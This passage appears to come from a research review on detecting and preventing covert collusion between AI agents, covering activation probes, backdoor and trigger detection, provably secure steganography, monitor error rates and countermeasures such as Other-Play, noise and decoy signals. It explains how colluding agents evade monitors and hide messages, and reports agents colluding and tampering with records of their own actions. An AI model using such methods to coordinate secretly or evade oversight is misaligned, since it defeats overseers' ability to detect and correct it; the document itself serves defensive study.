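Rose and colleagues also tested their committee-trained probes on collusion that nobody had asked for. In a peer-review task adapted from Shi and colleagues (2026), two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a bug cut their messages too short for either to check the other's work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway, in a way the researchers classed as collusion. Claude Sonnet 5 found that the agents had put the coordination into words in only two of those rounds.

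The second task imitated the OpenAI message board. Agents could find a request for help on a shared board and post a solution. In 1,152 runs with teams of four, only four agents posted a solution. The next table compares the results for probes trained on Qwen3-32B.

| | Transfer | Stego | Peer review | Message board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
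| Deception Split | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

On peer review, three of the five methods did no better than guessing. The message-board figures are very uncertain because they rest on four positive cases and on a probe moved to a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. That model's activations are shorter lists of numbers than Qwen's, so the researchers had to cut the lists to the same length.

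The labels may explain part of the failure. Rose and colleagues can't say whether the reviewers colluded or merely judged badly, and a careless approval might leave nothing for a collusion probe to find. A round also counted as collusion if only one agent had colluded, although collusion normally takes at least two. Mohsin and Rahman had no more success with their own probe, which scored 0.50 on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because the agents in those episodes discussed their collusion openly. White-box monitoring is therefore not yet reliably better than reading the messages at detecting collusion that arises without instructions, which would include a handshake that emerged in training.

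### Agents that know about the monitor

In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das and colleagues (2026) warned colluding agents that they were being monitored. According to Rose and colleagues, the probes still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but caught far fewer of them at a fixed threshold.

If the warning lowers every agent's score, the monitor can miss the colluders even though the AUROC doesn't change. Suppose two colluders score 5 and 6, two honest agents score 1 and 2, and the threshold is 4. If every score drops by 3, the colluders score 2 and 3 and the honest agents score −2 and −1. The AUROC is still 1, but the monitor now flags nobody.

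Mohsin and Rahman saw this in a similar test. Their probe's detection rate fell from 87% to 71% when agents learned of the monitor, and to 55% when colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms almost disappeared at the same time, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost detection. An overseer would therefore need to set the threshold using honest agents that know as much about the monitor as the suspects do.

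These agents only had a prompt telling them to hide, and training can do more to help a model evade detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work that defeated activation-based detectors by penalising a model during training for activations that looked different when a hidden trigger was present.

### Could a probe find a dormant handshake?

An agent with a handshake may behave normally for months before it meets a partner. The nearest evidence comes from single models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to have backdoors. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, took its activations for the answers "no" and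 "yes", and used the difference as the probe's weights. Without any information about the trigger, the probe separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

The probe worked on the prompt alone, so a similar probe might catch a handshake after the partner's signal arrives and before the agent responds. But the probe depended on the trigger being present, so it would not reveal a dormant handshake. The result is more than two years old and comes from models of the Claude 2 generation. Anthropic also warned that the clear signal might be a by-product of how it had inserted the backdoors.

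Later studies give reasons for caution. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, activation-based methods scored above 0.94 on a fixed trigger phrase that the model had learned well, but did worse when the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. Probes for the language of the text still indicated English through the middle and late layers. A probe for the eventual behaviour can therefore miss a trigger that has already taken effect.

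Finding the trigger beforehand is a separate problem, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. One approach is to search for prompts on which a suspect model's activations differ unusually from a comparison model's. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), prompts containing the trigger produced such differences in all eight backdoored models. Prompts that only resembled the trigger could produce them too, so an overseer might get a warning without guessing the trigger exactly, though the search still has to include something fairly close to it.

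Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from, which avoided the need to guess prompts. A few harmless fine-tuned versions of that trusted model showed which changes were normal. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 word fragments was part of the real trigger. However, the models were small, and an attacker who trained against the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

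A handshake that emerged by accident would involve no such attacker, but it could still be hard to find. Its signal might be a pattern that no single word would reveal, such as asking a question instead of making a statement. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol developed their code without any change to their weights, so comparing weights would not have detected it.

An overseer may find the internal features that respond to a signal and still not know how to switch off the agent's response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour that follows.

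### Whose activations can an overseer read?

A company that runs open-weight models can record their activations itself. For a closed model, it normally has to rely on the developer, because the service returns text, not activations. Developers have reasons to restrict access, since weights are valuable and easy to copy once they leak, and activations can reveal information from a customer's confidential prompts. Even specialist evaluators can lack this access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they need more of it because models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour.

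If the purchasing agent and the sales agent run on closed models from different developers, each developer can probe only its own model. Peak Suspicion could still work with one agent's score, but Deception Split needs scores from every agent. The developers could exchange scores without sharing activations, but they would have to trust each other's figures and put them on a common scale, since each model needs its own probe.

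When both agents are copies of one model, the developer can read the internal states of both. But the developer is also the only organisation able to run the probe, and it has a reason not to if the handshake brings it more business, as in the earlier example of a vendor whose agents favour one another.

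## What can no detector guarantee?

Even if the developer runs the probe and gives an outside overseer the weights, the logs and the chance to run both agents, the overseer could still miss a handshake. There may be too many possible signals to test, or the signalling may look almost exactly like normal behaviour. Colluders may be so rare that most alarms are false. A signal can also be too ambiguous to act on, even when the overseer understands it.

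### Searching for the signal

A three-move opening in the prisoner's dilemma has 2³ = 8 possible forms, so an overseer can try them all. A twenty-move opening has 2²⁰, or about a million, which a computer can still test. But ten tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 50,000¹⁰ sequences, or about 10⁴⁷. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

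This calculation assumes that only one exact sequence works. If a share q of test inputs triggers the behaviour, N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. A 95% chance of triggering it at least once takes about 3,000 tests when q is 1 in 1,000, and about 3 billion when q is 1 in a billion. An overseer who can run both partners may not have to guess the signal, because the partners will give it themselves. The search is hardest when the partner belongs to another company, or when the agents signal only in conditions that the tests don't reproduce.

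A better search may not find a trigger that someone has hidden on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could add a backdoor and sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an efficient algorithm that can only query the original and altered versions has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which they differ.

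The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Roughly, the altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Finding an input that triggers the change would mean forging a signature. Even someone who has seen several triggering inputs cannot make a new one.

That theorem doesn't cover an overseer who can read the weights. But for two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from an observer with the full weights and training data. The trainer runs the standard algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to find a small group of nodes, all linked to each other, hidden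 in a random network.

All these proofs apply only when a trainer plants the trigger deliberately. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a trigger learned from labelled examples cannot be this well protected. If training taught a model to recognise the trigger, an overseer with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and get a working detector. A trigger too hard to learn could not have got into the model this way. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the attacker's and overseer's success rose together when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input. Neither did better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard secret.

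Kaneko's result doesn't cover triggers that someone writes directly into the weights, and it assumes the overseer already has examples of the trigger. It also doesn't quite fit agents that develop a signal together, because nobody labels their signals in advance. Still, given the result, ordinary training is unlikely to produce a trigger as hard to find as a signature check, and the overseer could get examples by running the agents together.

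The overseer could also try to recognise the signal when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. An attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but the same answer almost everywhere else. The defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

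The defender can learn from other inputs how the function normally behaves, then check whether its answer to the new input fits. With unlimited computing power, this nearly always works if the altered inputs are rare enough relative to the function's complexity. Rare triggers are harder to find in advance, but they help this defence because few of the defender's other inputs will have altered answers. With realistic computing power, the defence works for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently, but under cryptographic assumptions it fails for the class of all circuits of practical size. Christiano and colleagues also show that defence is impossible if the attacker can pick the trigger instead of receiving a random one.

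### When signalling looks normal

An overseer who records the right behaviour may still find too little difference between signalling and innocent agents to tell them apart. Relative entropy measures this difference in bits. It is the average, over innocent episodes, of the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between an episode's probability under innocent behaviour and its probability under signalling. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin used it to define how well a message is hidden.

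His approach leads to a limit on every possible test. If the difference is e bits per episode, a test that never raises a false alarm over n independent episodes misses the signalling with probability at least

2^(−ne).

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is 2⁻¹, or one half. An agent would produce a difference of this size if it used a certain phrase in 50% of episodes normally and 51.9% when signalling. Allowing false alarms 5% of the time lowers the minimum miss rate only to about 40%. The limit applies even to an overseer who knows both distributions exactly, so a real monitor would probably do worse.

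More data helps the overseer unless e is zero. Over 10,000 episodes, the minimum falls to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

A partner that knows what to look for needs much less data, since even a ten-bit code word makes chance matches rare. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proved that two parties who share a secret key can exchange such messages without any efficient monitor noticing. In their method, the sender hides each bit as follows:

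1. The sender drafts an ordinary message.
2. It applies a keyed function that turns the message into 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the results look random.
3. If the result is the bit it wants to send, it sends the message. Otherwise, it drafts a second message and sends that one whatever the result.

The receiver applies the same function to each message and recovers the right bit more than five times in eight. An error-correcting code repairs the mistakes. If the function were truly random, the messages sent would have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. A monitor that could spot the signalling could therefore tell the keyed function from a random one, which would contradict the proof's assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

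The parties must also be able to draw independent samples of normal behaviour, and no single message can be too predictable. In a later journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that one-way functions and the ability to sample are both necessary and sufficient for this kind of hiding. The 2002 version treats sampling as the weakest point, because a person may be unable to write independent drafts. A language model can produce as many drafts as needed. Rippin and colleagues found that agents with tools such as code execution can already build provably hidden schemes.

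Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, tested a version of this idea that needs no key. A small language model read incident reports and told another agent where to send each one. It also held a private bit unrelated to the task. For each report, it drafted up to 16 ordinary messages and sent the first one that a publicly known rule mapped to that bit. The receiver could recover the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and 98.6% of reports still went to the right place, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

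Monitors that didn't know the rule did no better than guessing. A monitor that knew the rule had an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 over 16, so small differences added up, as Cachin's limit allows. Pandey and colleagues then used a sender that kept the overall distribution of messages unchanged. The receiver still recovered the bit 97.7% of the time, but monitors performed close to chance unless they knew the true bit.

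For example, suppose each message includes a label that is normally 0 or 1 at random, and the private bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the sender sets the label equal to the bit, the labels still look random. Only someone who also knows the bits can see that they match.

A handshake would be harder to hide in this way, because an agent's group membership doesn't change from one message to the next. A member that always used the label 1 would stand out. To avoid this, partners would need a key that changes the code each time, as in Hopper and colleagues' method.

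If partners keep using one code word, the overseer may be able to find it by counting how often each pattern appears. Suppose innocent agents' behaviour is spread evenly over the 1,024 possible ten-bit patterns, and partners use their code word in 1% of 10,000 episodes. The code word would appear about 110 times, and every other pattern about 10 times. The overseer still has to know which ten features of the agents' behaviour to record.

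### Rare colluders and false alarms

Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 colludes, and a monitor catches 45% of colluders but also flags 5% of innocent agents. Among 100,000 agents, 100 collude and 99,900 are innocent. The monitor flags 45 colluders and 4,995 innocent agents, so only about 0.9% of its 5,040 alarms are correct.

The 45% comes from the best result Kaushik and colleagues obtained when agents had no guidance on how to signal and monitors had only general instructions. It is a generous estimate here because they counted a handshake as caught if the monitor flagged either partner. That 1 agent in 1,000 colludes is an assumption. If 1 in 10 did, half of the alarms would be correct.

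If 1 in 1,000 agents is a colluder, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045% before half of the alarms were correct. Even at 0.1%, the stricter of the two rates in Ghanem's proposal, about 31% of alarms would be correct. An overseer would also struggle to confirm such a low rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.045%, the overseer would need to run the monitor on about 6,700 innocent agents without a false alarm.

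A second test can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the overseer acts only when two such monitors both raise an alarm, about 7.5% of those joint alarms are correct, but the pair catches only 20% of colluders. Two monitors built on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Testing a whole group at once, as HELIOS does, would not remove the problem, because it doesn't make collusion more common.

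Whether 0.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. An overseer who shut down every flagged agent would shut down 111 innocent ones for each colluder. If an alarm only led to an easy follow-up test, such as swapping the agent's partner, the monitor could usefully cut the number of suspects from 100,000 to about 5,000.

### Understood but ambiguous

An overseer who knows a colluding group's exact code word can still be unsure which agents belong to the group. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is a member, members always give the ten-bit code word, and other agents match it by chance 1 time in 1,024. Among 1,024,000 agents, 1,024 are members and about 999 non-members match by chance. An agent that gives the code word therefore has about a 51% chance of being a member.

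That may be enough for a partner but not for the overseer. The accomplice in Kaushik and colleagues' game needed to be only a little over 20% sure of the schemer. An overseer may follow the English jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If punishing an innocent agent is ten times as bad as missing a guilty one, the overseer should punish only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

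Kaushik and colleagues describe this gap with two thresholds for the strength of the evidence in a message. A partner acts on evidence above the lower threshold, while a monitor acts only on evidence above the higher one. Agents can use messages that fall between the two thresholds to coordinate without being punished, which fits the behaviour of the monitors that understood a hint but held back.

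More evidence can reduce some of the uncertainty. If an agent gives the code word on two separate occasions and chance matches are independent, the probability that it is a member rises to about 99.9%. A vague remark is harder to judge because nobody knows how often honest agents would make it. Even proving that an agent belongs to a group does not show that any harm occurred.

The higher threshold also depends on what the overseer plans to do. If a needless check is one-twentieth as bad as missed collusion, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt is above 1/21, or about 5%. A 51% chance would justify a check but not punishment.

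### Does the harm show up in results?

The proofs about hidden triggers and messages describe the worst case, in which someone hides them as well as possible. Training keeps any signal that works well enough, so the signals agents learn can be easier to find. An overseer could find TF1's three-move opening in at most eight tests. But if training penalises agents whenever a monitor catches them, it also favours better hiding. GPT-5.6 Sol's pairs got all their final summaries past a monitor without any special training, so even imperfect hiding can be good enough against the monitors in use.

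An overseer can also look for the harm that collusion causes instead of the signal that triggers it. This works even if the agents' messages look completely normal. Detection takes longer when the harm is small or when results vary a lot for innocent reasons.

Suppose a purchasing agent pays its partners 2% too much, prices normally vary with a standard deviation of 10%, and the company knows what the average price should be. If the company checks only deals with partners, it needs about 155 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the overcharge at a 5% false-positive rate. If it doesn't know who the partners are and they account for 5% of deals, the overcharge averages 0.1% across all deals, and the company needs to check about 62,000 of them. By then it will have overpaid by roughly the price of 62 average deals. Halving the overcharge would quadruple the number of deals needed, so the company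 would lose twice as much before it noticed.

An overseer who checks bidders one at a time can also miss collusion, because bidders can collude while each bidder's own record looks perfectly competitive (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*). Suppose two bidders each make bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid. If the bids are independent, the seller receives 2/3 on average. If the bidders always make the same bid, the seller receives 1/2 on average, a quarter less. Each bidder's own bids are spread evenly in both cases, so a test that looks at one bidder at a time catches colluders no more often than it flags innocent bidders, however much data it uses.

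Comparing the two bidders reveals the link, but honest bidders can be linked too. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum network. Many pairs' bids already moved together closely. To keep false positives at 5%, a test would have to ignore correlations below a threshold, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. A longer record would not lower that threshold. Some of the links came from operators that lawfully ran several bidding identities.

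Copies of one language model can also make correlated decisions without a handshake. In an experiment with 20 models, bids from two deployments of the same model had an average correlation of 0.053 after the researchers removed the effects of public information, compared with close to zero for different models. An overseer who found such a correlation would not know whether the agents had recognised each other or merely reasoned alike.

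Audits of regret have a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues' simulations suggest that an audit lenient enough to pass honest but erratic bidders would also pass these colluders. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that a weaker test, which checks only whether one fixed price would have earned a seller more overall, can pass algorithms that a rival could manipulate into charging high prices.

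Results can also arrive too late or be unreliable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after it happened. Some of the agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. An overseer who relies on results therefore needs at least some records that the agents cannot change.

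The purchasing company can learn from repeated small losses because it can keep trading and collecting data after each one. But when one agent checks another's work, collusion may involve letting through only one serious error, and the first visible result could be the accident that the check was supposed to prevent.

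## How can overseers prevent or break a convention?

Overseers have good reason to act before they find any collusion, because they might not notice it until the accident happens. Developers can train agents so that private codes are less likely to form. Companies that use the agents can make a code harder to maintain, or ensure that agents gain nothing by colluding. Each of these measures also hinders honest agents that need to work together.

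### Training agents not to rely on a code

The best-developed training methods come from research on zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must work together at their first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two agents each pull a lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Separately trained agents that choose among the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out without prior agreement.

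Other-Play leads agents to that choice by relabelling the game during training. Before each game, the program shuffles the labels of everything that could be swapped without changing the game, separately for each player. An agent that always pulled "lever 4" would usually find its partner pulling a different lever, but the tenth lever is never shuffled. In Hanabi, the program shuffles the card colours. This prevents codes like one that arose without Other-Play, in which a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to another.

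Hanabi agents from ordinary self-play scored about 24 of the 25 possible points with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32 and barely changed the score with training partners. Agents that also practised predicting which cards were playable scored 17.65 with agents from other runs without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

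Other-Play removes only codes built on interchangeable options, and the developer has to identify those options beforehand. One Hanabi agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so shuffling the colours would not disrupt its code. TF1's opening of two cooperations and a defection would also survive, because cooperating and defecting have different payoffs and Other-Play could not swap them.

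A year later, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changed how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At every step, the agent assumes that all earlier moves came from a fixed strategy, which at first moves at random, and that all later moves will come from the strategy it is now learning. Random moves reveal nothing about what a partner knows, so the agent relies only on facts that the game makes visible, such as the colour of a card.

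A small game shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or quit and earn the pair 1 point. Bob can quit and earn the pair 0.5 points, or guess the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Pairs trained by self-play use the light as a code for the animal and score 10. When Alice and Bob come from different training runs, about half the time they have opposite codes and score −10.

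A Bob trained with off-belief learning treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. A guess is then worth (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average, so he quits for 0.5. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from quitting and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it, whichever training run Bob came from.

In Hanabi, agents trained this way averaged 20.92 points with their training partners and 20.85 with partners from other runs, which shows how well agents can play without codes. The researchers then repeated the training with the new strategy in place of the random one, so that agents could start to draw inferences from each other's moves in a controlled way. By the fourth level, agents averaged 24.10 with their training partners and 23.76 with partners from other runs, compared with 24.14 and 21.77 for Other-Play on the same type of network.

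Much simpler changes have since matched these results. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, increased a standard training bonus that rewards agents for varying their choices. The bonus pulls agents back towards choosing evenly among their options, so a lucky early success with one signal, which grew into a code in the urn model, is less likely to do so here. After training, the agents always take their preferred action. In two-player Hanabi, the average score with partners from other runs rose from 15.45 to 24.45, slightly above the score from the researchers' own version of off-belief learning. The score with training partners fell by only 0.03.

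A large bonus can also destroy useful coordination. In a version of the cat-and-dog game that deducted 8 points for removing the barrier, a bonus large enough to eliminate the code also made Alice quit for 1 point, although removing the barrier would have earned 2.

Self-play does not always produce private codes. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent trained by self-play that did about as well with partners from other training runs as with its own, and attributes this to how the agent represents the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead gives agents a shared cue from the game, namely what both are attending to.

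If regulators or customers wanted several developers to adopt such a method, each developer would write its own version. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven versions of Other-Play in one card game. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so small programming differences hardly mattered.

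### When agents gain from a secret code

The players in all these games share one score. A private code is a weakness there, because the agents are meant to play well with strangers later. TF1's training rewarded it when strangers did badly, and a vendor that wanted to widen its lead over rivals would train its agents the same way. Such training would still reward agents for recognising partners after Other-Play had removed the interchangeable signals, and they could use any signal that was left. Mixed-play addresses recognition more directly by making partners harder to identify during training, but its developers also tested it in games with a shared score.

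Making separately trained agents compatible could help them collude. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired pricing programs from different training runs, their patterns didn't fit together and prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. A training method that gave every run the same pattern might remove that protection for customers.

Off-belief learning has a different problem in games with conflicting interests, which Hu and colleagues left to future work. In such games, a partner's past behaviour is often the best guide to whether it can be trusted. A purchasing agent that treated a supplier's past moves as random could not learn that the supplier breaks its promises.

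With language models, a developer can try a written rule instead of new training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had models play the cat-and-dog game with models from other developers. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. When the researchers added a rule to the prompts telling the agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently removed the barrier. The rule reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2.

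The rule also made agents too cautious. They kept taking the safe option even in games where they could have safely built a convention as they went along. Following the rule raised their scores, so they had no reason to break it, but an agent that benefits from a code would have one.

### Changing partners, models and memories

Organisations sometimes rotate staff so that corrupt relationships have less time to form. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) includes rotation among the human methods that might carry over to AI agents. Rotation should work best against codes that a pair builds through practice, as GPT-5.6 Sol's pairs did. It won't break a code stored in a model's weights if the next partner is another copy of that model.

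Rotating partners also weakens reciprocity between honest agents. With the tournament's payoffs, the threat of retaliation deters immediate cheating only if the chance of another round with the same partner is above one half. An overseer who rotated partners often enough to push the chance below that would remove a reason for honest agents to treat each other well.

Hiding or changing agents' names would stop an agent from favouring a partner by name. But it could also make a handshake more useful, since agents would have no other way to recognise one another, and it would erase the reputations of reliable suppliers. As a compromise, the overseer could give agents temporary names and keep a private list of which agent has which name, so that it could still check whether one vendor's agents favour each other.

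Mixing models from different developers may not help much against collusion in general. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents ran rival firms. On a scale from 0 to 4, collusion averaged about 3.2 when the firms used different models and 3.0 when they used the same one. But the firms only had to divide two products between them, which they could do by watching each other's output. Two models are less likely to arrive separately at the same arbitrary code, as Gemini and GPT-5.2 showed with the light. Mixing models is therefore more likely to disrupt a handshake at a first meeting than to stop firms from dividing a market, but it would also cause misunderstandings between honest agents.

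Clearing shared memory removes a code only if the agents have stored it there. When OpenAI cleared one message board, its agents built another. In ordinary business, clearing everything would also delete the agents' legitimate agreements. A company could instead keep a plain record of prices, deliveries and complaints, and delete only the wording of past messages.

### Rewording messages and adding noise

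An overseer can have another model paraphrase every message before delivery. This removes signals that depend on exact wording, but hidden signals have survived paraphrasing in studies by Mathew and colleagues and by Dineen and colleagues. Because a paraphraser has to preserve a message's meaning, agents can still signal through that meaning, for example by choosing which of two true facts to mention.

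A fixed message form gives agents fewer ways to hide a signal. Suppose a sales agent may send only a price, a quantity and a delivery date. The cents in the price can still take 100 values, which is enough to carry about 6.6 bits, or two-thirds of a ten-bit code word. Rounding each total to a whole euro would remove this channel and change the bill by at most 50 cents. The form's larger drawback is that the sales agent can no longer warn the buyer that a part is about to go out of production.

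Overseers can add noise that garbles the agents' signals without restricting which messages they choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player misreads each of the other's moves with probability 0.05. A handshake of k moves succeeds only if both players read all k moves correctly, which happens with probability 0.95^(2k). The agents can counter the noise by sending each move three times and going by the majority. A move is then misread only if at least two of its three copies are, which happens 0.725% of the time.

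| Length of code | Chance that a random opening matches | Both read it correctly | Both read it correctly if they send each move three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 1 in 8 | 74% | 96% |
| 7 moves | 1 in 128 | 49% | 90% |
| 20 moves | about 1 in a million | 13% | 75% |

Without error correction, the colluders have to choose between a short code that strangers often match and a long one that usually fails. Error correction lets them use a code that strangers rarely match and that is still fairly reliable, but it lengthens the 20-move code to 60 moves. An overseer could keep them from finishing it by also changing partners every 50 rounds. Agents that communicate in text are harder to stop because they can repeat a signal many times in one message.

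The same noise also sharply lowers honest players' scores. Two tit-for-tat players would normally score 600 points each over 200 rounds. If each misreads 5% of the other's moves, their average falls to about 459. More forgiving strategies would lose less, but colluders can be forgiving too, as Southampton's programs were. An overseer would do better to add noise only to details that honest agents don't need, such as the exact second a message arrives.

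### Making the signal untrustworthy

An overseer that suspects a particular signal can test for a handshake by giving that signal itself. It could also break the handshake by regularly sending in imitators.

The share of imitators needed to break a convention depends on how long partners deal with each other. Suppose colluders defect permanently after a partner's first defection. Over n rounds, a colluder that trusts the signal earns 3n points with a genuine partner and n − 1 with an imitator. If nobody trusted the signal and everyone defected, it would earn n. Trusting the signal remains worthwhile until imitators make up more than 2n/(2n + 1) of those who give it. This threshold is two-thirds for a single round, 95% for ten rounds and 99.7% for the 193 rounds that followed Southampton's code word. Imitators therefore work much better if the overseer also keeps dealings short.

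An overseer needs fewer decoy signals if it penalizes agents that act on them. Suppose a reviewing agent gains 2 points whenever it approves a partner's faulty code. The overseer submits some faulty code of its own with the partner's signal attached, and takes away 20 points if the reviewer approves it. If a share d of the signals are decoys, colluding loses the reviewer points on average when 20d is greater than 2(1 − d), that is, when d is above 1/11, or about 9%. The overseer has to make sure that the planted faults never reach users, and honest reviewers will spend time on code that nobody needs.

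These calculations assume that the agents can learn from being cheated. A model whose weights and notes never change will keep cooperating with partners that send the signal. TF1, for example, would cooperate with each new partner that opened with CCD, however many earlier ones had cheated it. The overseer would have to retrain such a model on its encounters with imitators, and retraining might push it towards a new signal instead of away from collusion. That would restart the cycle in Robson's model.

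An overseer also can't imitate a code that depends on a secret key unless it can run a copy of an agent that holds the key. And if honest agents use the suspected signal, such as a certificate proving that a message came from the right company, an overseer that abused it would damage trust that everyone needs.

### Why a written ban was not enough

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested bans and penalties in a simulated market. In each round, two agents acting as firms decided how much to make of two products, and the price of each product fell as total output rose. The agents aimed to maximise profit. Nobody told them to collude and they could not message each other, but they often specialised in one product each and left the other to their rival.

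The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules. In the second, the agents' prompts banned collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program checked the public market data for signs of collusion. It first warned firms that showed such signs, then fined them 35%, 75% or 100% of their profits for the round, and could eventually suspend them. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour earned credits that reduced their fines.

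| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made no reliable difference, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this through incentives. If p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and G is what a firm gains by colluding, then a profit-seeking firm will stay honest if

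p × S ≥ G.

If a ban isn't enforced, S is zero, so agents still gain from colluding. By the same logic, Hayler and colleagues' written rule worked because the behavior it prescribed already earned agents more.

The drop from 50% to 5.6% probably overstates the benefit to customers. The program fined firms for the same patterns of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms had a reason to reduce those patterns whether or not they competed harder. The lower profits are consistent with more competition, but the fines themselves account for part of the fall. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, which suggests that the threat alone was seldom enough. The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to stay just below the program's fixed thresholds.

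Fines would be harder to use against handshakes, because monitors miss many of them and also flag innocent agents. Suppose collusion gains an agent 100 euros a deal, and a monitor catches 45% of colluders but also flags 5% of innocent agents. Colluding then raises an agent's chance of being fined by only 40 percentage points, since an honest agent already risks a fine. To deter collusion, the fine must be at least 100/0.40 = 250 euros, and an honest agent would lose an average of 12.50 euros a deal to false alarms. Any fine also works only if the agent's goal takes the money into account, or if its owner pays and changes the agent in response.

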